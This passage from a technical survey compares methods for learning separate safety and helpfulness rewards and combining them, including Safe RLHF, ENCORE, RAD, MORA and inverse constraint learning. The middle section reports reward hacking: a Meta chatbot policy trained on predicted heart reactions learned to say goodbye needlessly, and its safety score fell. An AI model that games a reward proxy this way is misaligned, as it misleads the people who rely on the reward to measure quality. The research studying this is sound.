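An accuracy of 16.7% is much worse than guessing, so the models without reasons had largely learned to prefer a colour. On picking, the equality variant scored 28 points higher than the single-task model, but training on a second task accounts for six of those points. Most of the benefit of reasons depended on the loss that restricts the remainder. Without it, average accuracy on the two tasks fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.0% of the two-task model without reasons.

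Providing reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was nearly as useful, with 78.3% on picking. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task raised accuracy slightly, to 86.7%. Adding comparisons did not make up for missing reasons, since the model without reasons reached only 69.3% with 2,000 comparisons per task, while the equality variant scored 73.3% with 200.

The advantage was less consistent with all four tasks. On numerical inputs, the equality variant averaged 87.8%, compared with 86.4% without reasons, and did worse on pulling. On images, it averaged 98.5%, compared with 70.5% without reasons. Training on several tasks already weakens the link between colour and success, and this seems to have been almost enough on numerical inputs, even without reasons.

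Training on several tasks is probably also why the reasons work. The reason's vector comes from text, so it contains no information about what "larger" looks like to the robot. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the encoder could represent redness along the "larger" direction and satisfy all the losses. That shortcut fails when the same reason is also given for choosing a blue cube. Hwang and colleagues always trained ReCouPLe on tasks with opposite colours, so their results don't show that a reason would solve the toy-box problem, where only one colour pattern exists.

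### A task without comparisons

A second experiment tested transfer to a new task in Meta-World, another robot simulator. The models were trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, then tested on picking up and placing without a wall. The model without reasons scored 54.7% on the new task, barely above chance. The equality variant scored 66.3% and the inequality variant 62.7%. With only 100 test comparisons, each figure has a sampling error of about five points, so it is unclear which variant is better. None of the models did well even on the closest training task, where accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 65.7%.

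Hwang and colleagues then used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded trajectories. In both simulators, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards had higher task success than those trained with the baselines' rewards, so the gains in accuracy carried over to behaviour.

All the choices and reasons were synthetic. In ManiSkill, a program always chose the trajectory with the larger cube. In Meta-World, it chose the trajectory with the higher total under the simulator's own reward, then drew a reason at random from that reward's components, favouring those that had contributed most to the difference. If grasping contributed 2 points and lifting 1, it gave grasping as the reason 73% of the time. People may give vague or mistaken reasons, or a convenient reason instead of the decisive one. The experiments measured accuracy and task success, but not safety violations. Some Meta-World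 reasons concerned getting past a wall, but the results don't include how often the robot hit anything.

### Reasons and judgements from people

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons in a simulated off-road navigation task, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". Their reward model has one head that predicts the reward and another that predicts the tags from the same internal representation. Predicting the tags encourages the network to represent clearance, but unlike ReCouPLe, this method doesn't require the reward to depend on clearance.

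The team compared this method with a simple penalty that keeps rewards small and similar from one moment to the next. The table shows the results at the higher of two weights on the learned reward. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. Three annotators compared trajectories without knowing which policy produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Clearance from obstacles | Success | Annotators' preference |
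|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing penalty | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped when there was no smoothing. With smoothing, they slightly increased clearance but lowered success. However, at the lower weight, combining reasons with smoothing gave the highest success rate, 78.3% compared with 75.0% for smoothing alone. In such a small study, it is hard to tell whether the reasons themselves helped or whether any sensible restriction on the reward would have had the same effect.

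When people give a reason for a choice, they identify the component that decided it but don't judge the others. Someone who picks the safer of two trajectories may not mention that the other was faster. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets people name as many criteria as they like, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. For a task in which a robot moves toast to a plate, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of trajectories, using 41 different names for the criteria. A single reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and returns a score for that criterion, which keeps the components separate.

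The policy then learns to act according to a list of target scores. Across four tasks on real robots, it performed 38 percentage points better than the next best method. Policies trained only on whether the task succeeded often dropped plates, while the new method could also learn from judgements of how carefully the robot handled them. Torne and colleagues did not test whether a carefulness score learned on one task stays accurate on another.

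### Safety justifications in a learned world model

Collecting comparisons about danger normally requires examples of dangerous behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use a world model, a simulator learned from recordings, to avoid producing new examples in the real environment. They tested their four-step method, DROPJ, in a car-racing video game that stood in for the real world.

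First, a network called a world model learns from 600 recorded drives to predict the next image after each action. The recordings must include some unsafe driving, or the world model can't reproduce it. A person then uses the world model as a driving simulator for about five minutes and deliberately visits unsafe places such as the grass. Next, the person judges pairs of short clips from those drives, and a reward model learns from the answers. Finally, a planner uses the world model to predict the results of 15 possible action sequences, chooses the one with the highest total reward, carries out its first four actions and plans again.

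For each pair of clips, the annotator says whether each one is safe. The annotator says which is better only if both are safe. The answers become training targets for the probability that the first clip is preferred.

| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
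| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

Safety overrides the task preference in two ways. An unsafe clip always loses to a safe one, however fast the driving. Safety also influences the reward more strongly because its target is 1, while the target for a task preference is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss for a target of 0.75 is lowest when the better clip scores about 1.1 points higher, but with a target of 1, a larger lead always reduces the loss. When two clips start with equal scores, the gradient on their difference is also twice as large for a safety answer as for a task preference.

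Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that the resulting reward puts safety first. Their argument shows that safety influences training more strongly, but it doesn't make safety a constraint on the policy, so enough progress along the track could still outweigh a short time on the grass.

The car drove much more cautiously. With 500 comparisons, it spent significantly less time on the grass than the two cars trained on the same number of plain preferences, whether or not annotators could call two clips equal (p = 0.02 and p = 0.004). It also slowed down for bends and earned a lower game score than the better of those two cars. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the game's true reward scored higher but drove roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The safety questions added about half a second per comparison.

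Justifications help mainly by identifying which choices should count for more. Annotators who gave plain preferences already favoured clips in which the car stayed on the road, so most of this improvement can't have come from learning that grass is bad. If the target for task preferences rises from 0.75 to 1, DROPJ becomes effectively the same as plain preferences with an "equal" option.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The annotator named the most serious hazard in each pair and chose a clip, and each hazard had its own target. With targets of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the targets had the opposite effect. This small difference matters because a target of 0.95 fits best when the chosen clip leads by about 2.9 points, while a target of 1 sets no limit on the lead. When the team lowered the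 target for collisions with cars, both collisions and pothole hits rose, partly because collisions pushed the car into potholes.

Randomly answering 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips barely changed how long DROPJ's car spent on the grass. Errors about safety were more harmful, and performance collapsed once they exceeded about 15%. A second annotator disagreed with the first on only 2% of the safety comparisons that both answered, and the car trained on the second annotator's answers stayed off the grass entirely. But both annotators understood the instructions equally well, and most safety judgements in this game are easier than deciding whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous.

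The justifications did not prevent causal confusion. The car still drove well when the colour of either the road or the grass changed, but its performance dropped sharply when both changed. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. DROPJ uses the word "unsafe" to decide how much a comparison counts, but nothing in its loss ties the reward to the feature that made the clip unsafe.

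## Combining the scores: weights and safety limits

A developer with separate scores has to combine them, either by taking a weighted sum or by setting a limit on the harm score. Researchers have tried both on language models.

### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Suppose response P scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and response Q scores 0.6 and 0.9, all out of 1. Adding the scores with equal weights gives P 1.4 and Q 1.5, so Q ranks higher. If the developer records helpfulness out of 4, as in HelpSteer2, P's helpfulness becomes 3.6 and Q's becomes 2.4. P then ranks higher, with 4.1 to Q's 3.3, because helpfulness counts four times as much as before. Dividing its weight by 4 restores the original order.

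One solution is to rescale every component to the same variance, as Go and colleagues did. This makes the weights comparable, but their effect depends on the data used for rescaling. For example, a safety score might be 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. If half the responses are unsafe, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an unsafe response scores two standard deviations below a safe one. If only 1% are unsafe, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the gap is about ten standard deviations. The same weight penalises an unsafe response about five times as heavily in the second dataset. A developer who moves the reward model to new data should keep the old scaling or refit the weights.

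A component can also rank responses perfectly and have almost no effect on the total. If a safety head gives every safe response 0.52 and every unsafe one 0.48, its accuracy is 100%, but at equal weights a helpfulness lead of 0.05 outweighs the 0.04 safety gap. The problem is worse when a developer adds a learned score to the reward for a new task, as Lin and Brown did, because the two scales are unrelated.

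### ENCORE: less weight for rules with scattered ratings

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight each safety rule according to how widely its ratings are spread. With GPT-4's help, they chose ten rules from a pool of 100, including one against stereotyping people by race, gender or sexual orientation. Llama 3 70B then rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had already chosen the better response.

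The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses that get each possible rating. If every response gets the same rating, the entropy is 0. If the ratings fall evenly on five values, it is 1.61. Li and colleagues compared each rule's entropy with its accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined.

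ENCORE turns the entropies into weights that add up to 1:

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small τ gives almost all the weight to the rules with the lowest entropy. At the default τ of 2, the adjustment is mild. With five possible ratings, no rule can get more than about 2.2 times the weight of another.

Li and colleagues trained reward models with one head per rule, starting from two 8-billion-parameter models, and tested them on the safety pairs in RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Do Not Answer" contains requests that a chatbot should refuse, and the next column covers harmless questions that it should answer.

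| Starting model | Weights | Do Not Answer | Harmless questions | All safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | Equal | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| | Gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| | ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| FsfairX | Equal | 84.5 | 42.0 | 77.7 |
| | Random | 86.0 | 51.2 | 80.6 |
| | ENCORE | 90.4 | 68.8 | 83.1 |

ENCORE beat equal weights by 3.0 points on one model and 5.4 on the other, and unlike a gating network such as ArmoRM's, it needs no extra training. With Skywork-Reward, nearly all the improvement was on Do Not Answer, while with FsfairX most of it was on harmless questions. Both models had the same training ratings and therefore the same weights, which suggests that the benefit depends on which heads make mistakes. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the combined score.

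ENCORE also offers a proof that high-entropy rules deserve little weight, but the proof covers only uninformative rules. It shows that if a rule doesn't rate preferred responses above rejected ones, fitting weights with the Bradley-Terry loss leaves its weight near zero. A rule can have high entropy and still be informative. One that rates the better response 1 and the worse response 0 in every pair is perfect, with an entropy of 0.69. A rule that gives every response a 3 is useless, but its entropy is zero, so ENCORE gives it the largest weight. The correlation was therefore only observed for these ten rules, and a developer should check it again on any new set.

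Entropy also doesn't measure severity. Raters' scores may vary widely on a vaguely worded rule about a grave harm, and ENCORE would then reduce that rule's weight. A more careful method would use separate numbers for how far to trust a score and how much the harm matters.

### Training on helpfulness, safety and users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a policy on three separate reward models and then tested it on the public. One model learned helpfulness and another learned safety, both from annotators' comparisons. The third, P[Love], predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will mark a response with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share of hearts in its million training examples to 10%.

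Each reward model scored only the responses to its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each objective counted in training overall. The team kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test, each policy answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
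|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often react as a conversation ends. The policy with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes on every turn. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot not trained on P[Love], the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Even after training, P[Love] correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but it was a mistake to treat a heart as a sign of a good answer.

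Han and colleagues' detailed results show that the safety score also fell, by similar amounts at both weights, although they say in their introduction that their policies maintained safety. P[Love] sometimes penalises justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering these examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. But adding a third objective reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 23% in the most aggressive version. To stop the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only while the helpfulness score stays high, instead of adding the rewards together.

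### A weight compared with a limit

Such a condition works differently from a weight. Suppose response A has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, and response B has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1. If the reward is helpfulness minus λ times cost, the totals are

A: 0.9 − 0.6λ  and  B: 0.5 − 0.1λ

and A wins until λ passes 0.8. A cost limit of 0.2 excludes A at any weight, however helpful it is.

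A cost limit can also select a response that no weight would. For example, a third response, C, has a helpfulness of 0.65 and a cost of 0.3. Its total is lower than A's when λ is 0.8 or less and lower than B's when λ is 0.8 or more, so no weight selects it, even though it is a reasonable compromise. With a cost limit of 0.3, C is the most helpful response allowed.

However, a limit needs a well-calibrated cost model. Adding 0.15 to every cost doesn't change the rankings under a weighted sum, but it raises B's cost to 0.25, above the limit of 0.2. Comparisons alone can't reveal such a shift.

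### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, first released in 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) set the zero point with an extra label: annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe. For each pair of responses, annotators also say which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful, so they don't have to decide how much danger a useful answer is worth.

The helpfulness choices train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmfulness choices and the safety labels together, a combination that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also describes. If response 1 is the more harmful of the two, the loss for the pair is

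−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and puts responses in order of harm. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. If the labels alone determined the score, a cost of 2 would mean an 88% chance that annotators call the response unsafe, and a cost of −2 would mean a 12% chance.

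The policy then has to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit d. Standard training algorithms can't enforce such a limit directly, so *Safe RLHF* uses a Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a penalty of adjustable size. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), with r for the reward and c for the cost, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)

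and the multiplier λ changes as training goes on. If the policy's average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the average cost is below it, λ falls and the policy has more freedom to be helpful. The usual KL penalty still applies.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

where α is a step size and J is a moving average of how far the cost exceeds the limit. With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and J = 0.5, λ rises to 1.05. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. However, the step is proportional to λ, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly if the policy then becomes more harmful. The training also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that the size of each update doesn't grow with the penalty. When λ is 4, the reward gets 20% of the weight and the cost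 80%.

At every point in training, then, the policy trains on a weighted difference, and the limit only determines how the weight changes. In the example above, with an average cost limit of 0.2, the best solution has λ = 0.8, which gives A and B equal totals. The policy gives response A 20% of the time and response B the rest of the time, for an average cost of exactly 0.2 and an average helpfulness of 0.58. A limit on the average therefore still allows A, which a limit on each response would exclude.

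*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset behind much of this work, reports an early test in which training Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, lowered the costs of its responses to deliberately provocative prompts and raised the rewards of its responses to ordinary ones. Learned cost and reward models scored the responses, so the test could have missed overoptimisation. The helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safe label, so asking separate questions does seem to have produced separate components. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness were nearly identical.

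Later papers try to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished policy meets the limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a screening test on held-out data, which a policy passes only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. The resulting guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model and applies only to prompts like those in the test. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

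### Limiting the worst costs instead of the average

An average can hide rare, severe harm. If nine responses have a cost of −12 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −10, which looks very safe even though one response in ten is dangerous. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs, using a method called RAD.

Sort a policy's costs from lowest to highest and let Q(q) be the cost at position q, so that Q(0.9) exceeds 90% of the costs. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of these values:

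ρ = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq

with q running from 0 to 1. If w is the same everywhere, ρ is the ordinary average. If w counts only the worst tenth, ρ is a measure that financial risk managers call conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the ten responses above, the average is −10 and the CVaR is 8.

RAD compares the new policy with the starting policy at each position and requires

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

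which says that the weighted improvements must add up to at least κ. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier rises when the policy misses the target. The costs of sampled responses give estimates of Q, and a smoothed version of the integral lets the training algorithm work out how each response affects it.

Because of the max in this formula, positions where the new policy is worse count as zero. Suppose the weights are equal and costs fall by 12 across 90% of positions but rise by 50 in the worst 10%. The improvements total 10.8, which satisfies a κ of 10 even though the most harmful responses have become much worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ only if no position gets worse, and they report that such deteriorations usually shrink towards zero by the end of training. Putting the weight on the worst costs protects better, since the improvements must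 then happen there.

They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. For a fair comparison, they gave Safe RLHF an average cost limit of −10 and RAD a κ of 10, since the starting policy's average cost was about 0. The second column of the table shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model called safe. The other columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used for training or model selection, where GPT-4o-mini judged whether RAD's or Safe RLHF's response was less harmful. All figures are averages over three training runs.

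| Weight on costs | Called safe by cost model | RAD less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Rising with q² | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
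| Wang (from insurance) | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

Safe RLHF scored 93% in the second column, and the starting policy scored 55%. Most versions of RAD did slightly better than Safe RLHF, but the equal and 90th-percentile weightings did not. This comparison is weak evidence because the same cost model was used to train the policies and to judge their responses.

HarmBench is a better test because the judge was independent. Equal weighting and the Wang formula did not beat Safe RLHF there. The other five weightings won more often than they lost, but only q² and exponential had a clear lead, of about ten and eight points respectively. For the other three, the gap was within the variation between training runs. The emphasis on high costs is a more likely cause of the clear leads than RAD's reinforcement learning algorithm, which differs from Safe RLHF's, because equal weighting used RAD's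 algorithm without that emphasis and gained nothing.

HarmBench still doesn't show whether RAD prevents rare, severe harms. The judge chose the less harmful response without rating the size of the difference, so avoiding a severe harm counted the same as avoiding a minor one. The only evidence about the worst cases comes from the cost model used in training, which gave the CVaR policy lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth of responses but a higher average cost. A policy could also do well on HarmBench by refusing everything. On the BeaverTails prompts, the reward model rated the 90th-percentile, CVaR and linear policies as less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the rest as about as helpful. The q² and exponential weightings look like the best candidates because they reduced harm with no measured loss of helpfulness, but human judges have not yet evaluated them.

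### Whether prompts put a ceiling on both goals

Setting weights or limits selects a point on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but the trade-off itself can also be improved. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) first show how steep it can be. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Training Llama 3 only on safety pairs raised the share of harmless responses from 46.7% to 90.4% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. Training only on helpfulness pairs raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless share to 30.0%.

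Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each safety prompt and scored them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. More than 30% got the lowest score, and sampling more responses did not improve the distribution. Choosing training pairs from larger samples didn't help either. When they trained on safety and helpfulness data together, the win rate stayed between 53% and 54% at all three sample sizes, and over 99% of responses were harmless. They argue that no response to a purely harmful request can score well on both helpfulness and safety, and that training on such requests therefore mostly teaches the policy to refuse.

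Part of this ceiling follows from the definition of helpfulness. Under the scoring prompt, the judge must ignore whether the content is illegal or dangerous, so a refusal to explain how to make a weapon has to score badly, and a working recipe scores well. No amount of sampling could produce a safe response that fully answers such a request. The result shows that the two scores conflict on these prompts, which the definition already implies, but it is weaker evidence about whether they conflict in ordinary use.

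The proposed remedy, MORA, takes safety prompts on which the average helpfulness score is below 3.5 and has a language model merge each one with an unrelated harmless request. For example, a user might ask for help with a spreadsheet and for a way into a colleague's email. The ideal answer helps with the spreadsheet and declines the email request, so it can be both safe and helpful.

The model writes four versions of each merged pair of requests, and the policy answers each version eight times. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels the answers safe or unsafe, and MORA discards any version whose eight answers all get the same label. A reward model then scores the remaining answers. MORA keeps the version with the widest score gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and those two answers become a training pair. In the main experiments, 5,856 such examples replaced the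 purely harmful prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3 trained on both goals at once.

| Training method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MO-ODPO, an earlier method | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The paper reports an average of 86.67 for MORA, 4.6 points above the best earlier method. The two figures in the table average 87.8, which would make the lead 5.8 points, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong. When training added the goals one after another, with truthfulness as a third goal, MORA reached 99.7% harmless responses and a 76.6% win rate, compared with 87.3% and 71.6% for the strongest competing method.

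MORA's harmlessness scores are probably inflated. Llama Guard 3 selected the training pairs and also scored the final test on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so the policy may have learned what that classifier accepts. Another language model judged helpfulness by comparing answers to ordinary prompts. Neither test included mixed requests, which MORA trains for, or harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even so, a ten-point gain in helpfulness with no loss of measured safety is large. It suggests that a team should examine its training prompts before spending much time tuning weights.

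### Should users set the safety weight?

A developer could let users choose the weights, and existing methods allow this without a new policy for each user. As Huang and colleagues describe it, MO-ODPO writes the weights into the prompt during training ("Helpfulness: 0.5, Harmlessness: 0.5"), so the same policy can respond to different settings. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates a response.

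The best reason to allow this is that people reasonably want different things. A nurse asking about overdoses needs details that would be out of place in an app for children, and a novelist may want violence that another reader would find upsetting. Similarly, Chittepu and colleagues argue that a medical system may need near-zero tolerance for harmful output, while a general assistant can accept more risk. A single strict limit subjects everyone to needless refusals. It also depends heavily on the cost model, because a limit of 0.2 forbids a response that scores 0.21 even if the difference is only noise.

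But the person who sets the weight is often not the one who would be harmed. Someone who wants instructions for a poison will choose the lowest safety weight available. Well-meaning users may also set it too low, since they tend to dislike even correct refusals, as the heart reactions at Meta show. They also can't tell from a setting of 0.8 how much risk they are accepting, because whether it permits a dangerous answer depends on the scales of the scores and on how helpful that answer is.

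A fixed limit is therefore better for serious harm to other people, and a user's weight is better for matters of taste and risks that mainly affect the user. The two can work together if the limit is applied first. With a cost limit of 0.2, no user can get response A. Suppose the remaining choice is between B and a response D with a helpfulness of 0.55 and a cost of 0.18. A user with a safety weight of 1 gets B, and one with a weight of 0.5 gets D.

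This arrangement needs a limit on each response, which training against an average doesn't provide. The developer would have to check responses as the policy produces them, and whatever users ask, the cost model would have to be accurate near the limit. None of the experiments with Safe RLHF, RAD or MORA let people choose their own weights, so there is no evidence yet on which weights they would pick or how much harm would follow.

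## Learning one safety constraint from demonstrations of several tasks

A developer can also learn a safety component from demonstrations, without asking anyone to judge what is dangerous. People avoid breaking plates whether they are making toast or clearing the table, and a robot could infer the rule by watching them do both. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar kitchen example to introduce inverse constraint learning. The learner gets the reward for a task and recordings of an expert doing the task safely. If the expert avoided an action that would have earned more reward, the action is probably forbidden. The paper tests the method, which comes from robotics, on simulated robots and, in one case, a real arm.

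A shared component learned from car passengers' choices can reward speed as well as safety. In inverse constraint learning, the developer specifies the reward for speed, so the constraint only has to account for the difference between the behaviour that maximises reward and the expert's behaviour.

But everything in that gap goes into the constraint, whether or not it concerns safety. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) tested their method on a simple game in which an agent should travel clockwise around a track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a golden tile. Stepping back and forth on one tile earns more points than going around, but the expert goes around, so the method learned to forbid the stepping. Here the constraint corrected a badly designed reward, but the method could also forbid a harmless shortcut that an expert avoids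 out of habit.

### What a safe demonstration rules out

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, gave an early version of the argument for several tasks that share one constraint. They assume that each demonstration is safe and optimal among the safe options, for instance the shortest safe route. Every place on the expert's route is then allowed, and every better route to the same goal must pass through at least one forbidden place, or the expert would have taken it.

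A grid of 25 cells has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. The table shows how many of these sets remain consistent with the demonstrations in one of the paper's examples.

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe routes | Also using the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Most of the information comes from routes the expert could have taken but didn't. The three remaining constraint sets differ over two cells, and no task on this grid has a higher-reward route that passes through only one of those cells, so further demonstrations can't show which set is correct.

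Chou and colleagues also prove that safe demonstrations can establish at most the outer layer of a forbidden region, as thick as the longest distance the robot can move in one step. Any route that goes deeper must first cross this layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided it. Not knowing whether the interior is forbidden makes no difference for the same robot, but a robot that can move farther in one step might pass over the layer into the interior.

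### Alternating between policy and constraint

The 2018 method samples many trajectories with lower task cost than the demonstrations, which Kim and colleagues consider infeasible for a robot with 30 state variables and episodes of 1,000 steps. Their algorithm instead uses reinforcement learning to find one highly rewarding policy at a time. It represents the constraint as a cost function c and alternates between two steps.

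The policy step trains a policy to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its total cost no higher than the expert's. It enforces this limit with Lagrangian training, as Safe RLHF does for language models. The constraint step then looks for the cost function that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert. If J(π, c) is the expected total cost of policy π, the step chooses c to maximise

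Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(expert, c)] − R(c)

after scaling the sum by the length of an episode. The regulariser R stops the choice from swinging too far between rounds. In the experiments, c is fitted by regression, with a target of 1 for states that the learner visited and −1 for states that the expert visited.

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room, and the expert always passes to the left of a table.

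| Route | Task reward | Truly allowed | Expert uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past a glass shelf | 10 | No | No |
| Left of the table | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Right of the table | 8 | Yes | No |
| Through the hall | 5 | Yes | No |

The first policy has no constraint, so it goes past the shelf. The constraint step then gives that route a high cost, so the next policy must take another route. If it goes left, it matches the expert, and the constraint step can no longer distinguish the two.

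Kim and colleagues prove that, on the training task, at least one of the constraints found during training produces a policy that earns at least as much task reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's cost under the true constraint by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps in an episode, and ε̄ is the average regret, meaning how far the constraint step's choices fall short, on average, of the best single choice in hindsight. More rounds of training shrink ε̄ towards zero.

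This guarantee concerns the policy's behaviour, not the accuracy of the learned constraint. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, the algorithm used 20 recorded trajectories to recover a speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006. It also recovered a rule that kept the ant on one side of a line. The researchers had told the algorithm that the rule was a linear function of velocity or position, so training only had to find the numbers in that function. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one exactly, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

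### Why one task is not enough

Reinforcement learning often rewards a policy for some randomness, which helps it explore. In the tray example, such a policy uses both 8-point routes and occasionally the hall. The expert uses neither the right-hand route nor the hall, so the constraint step can better separate the policy from the expert by giving those routes a cost as well. The learned constraint may eventually forbid everything the expert didn't happen to do.

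This mistake doesn't show on the original task, where the policy goes left, earns 8 and breaks nothing. It matters when the robot gets a new task, such as taking the tray to a chair on the right of the table, because the constraint blocks the route. A perfect safety record on the training task is therefore not evidence that the constraint can be reused on other tasks.

The multi-task version trains a separate policy for each task but one constraint for all of them. The tasks have different rewards but the same physics and true constraint. The constraint step adds up the differences between policy and expert across the tasks, considering only cost functions under which no expert has a total cost above zero. If a second expert takes a tray to the chair on the right, the constraint can no longer forbid that side of the table, but it may still forbid the hall until an expert walks through it.

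### When the demonstrations determine the constraint

To find out when demonstrations identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues describe each policy by a list ρ of how often it takes each action in each state. If a matching list c gives the costs, the policy's average cost is the dot product ρ · c. Policies with zero average cost lie on a flat boundary, a hyperplane, between the safe policies and the unsafe ones. Enough points on the boundary determine its position, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the costs up to scale.

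The lemma requires one expert policy for every combination of state and action, so a maze with 100 cells and four possible moves would need 400. Each expert must be optimal for its task, sit exactly on the safety limit, and behave in a way that no mixture of the other experts reproduces. The lemma also uses only the differences between the experts' lists of frequencies. Because every list adds up to 1, those differences can't identify a constant added to every cost. That constant has to be determined from the knowledge that the experts are exactly on the limit.

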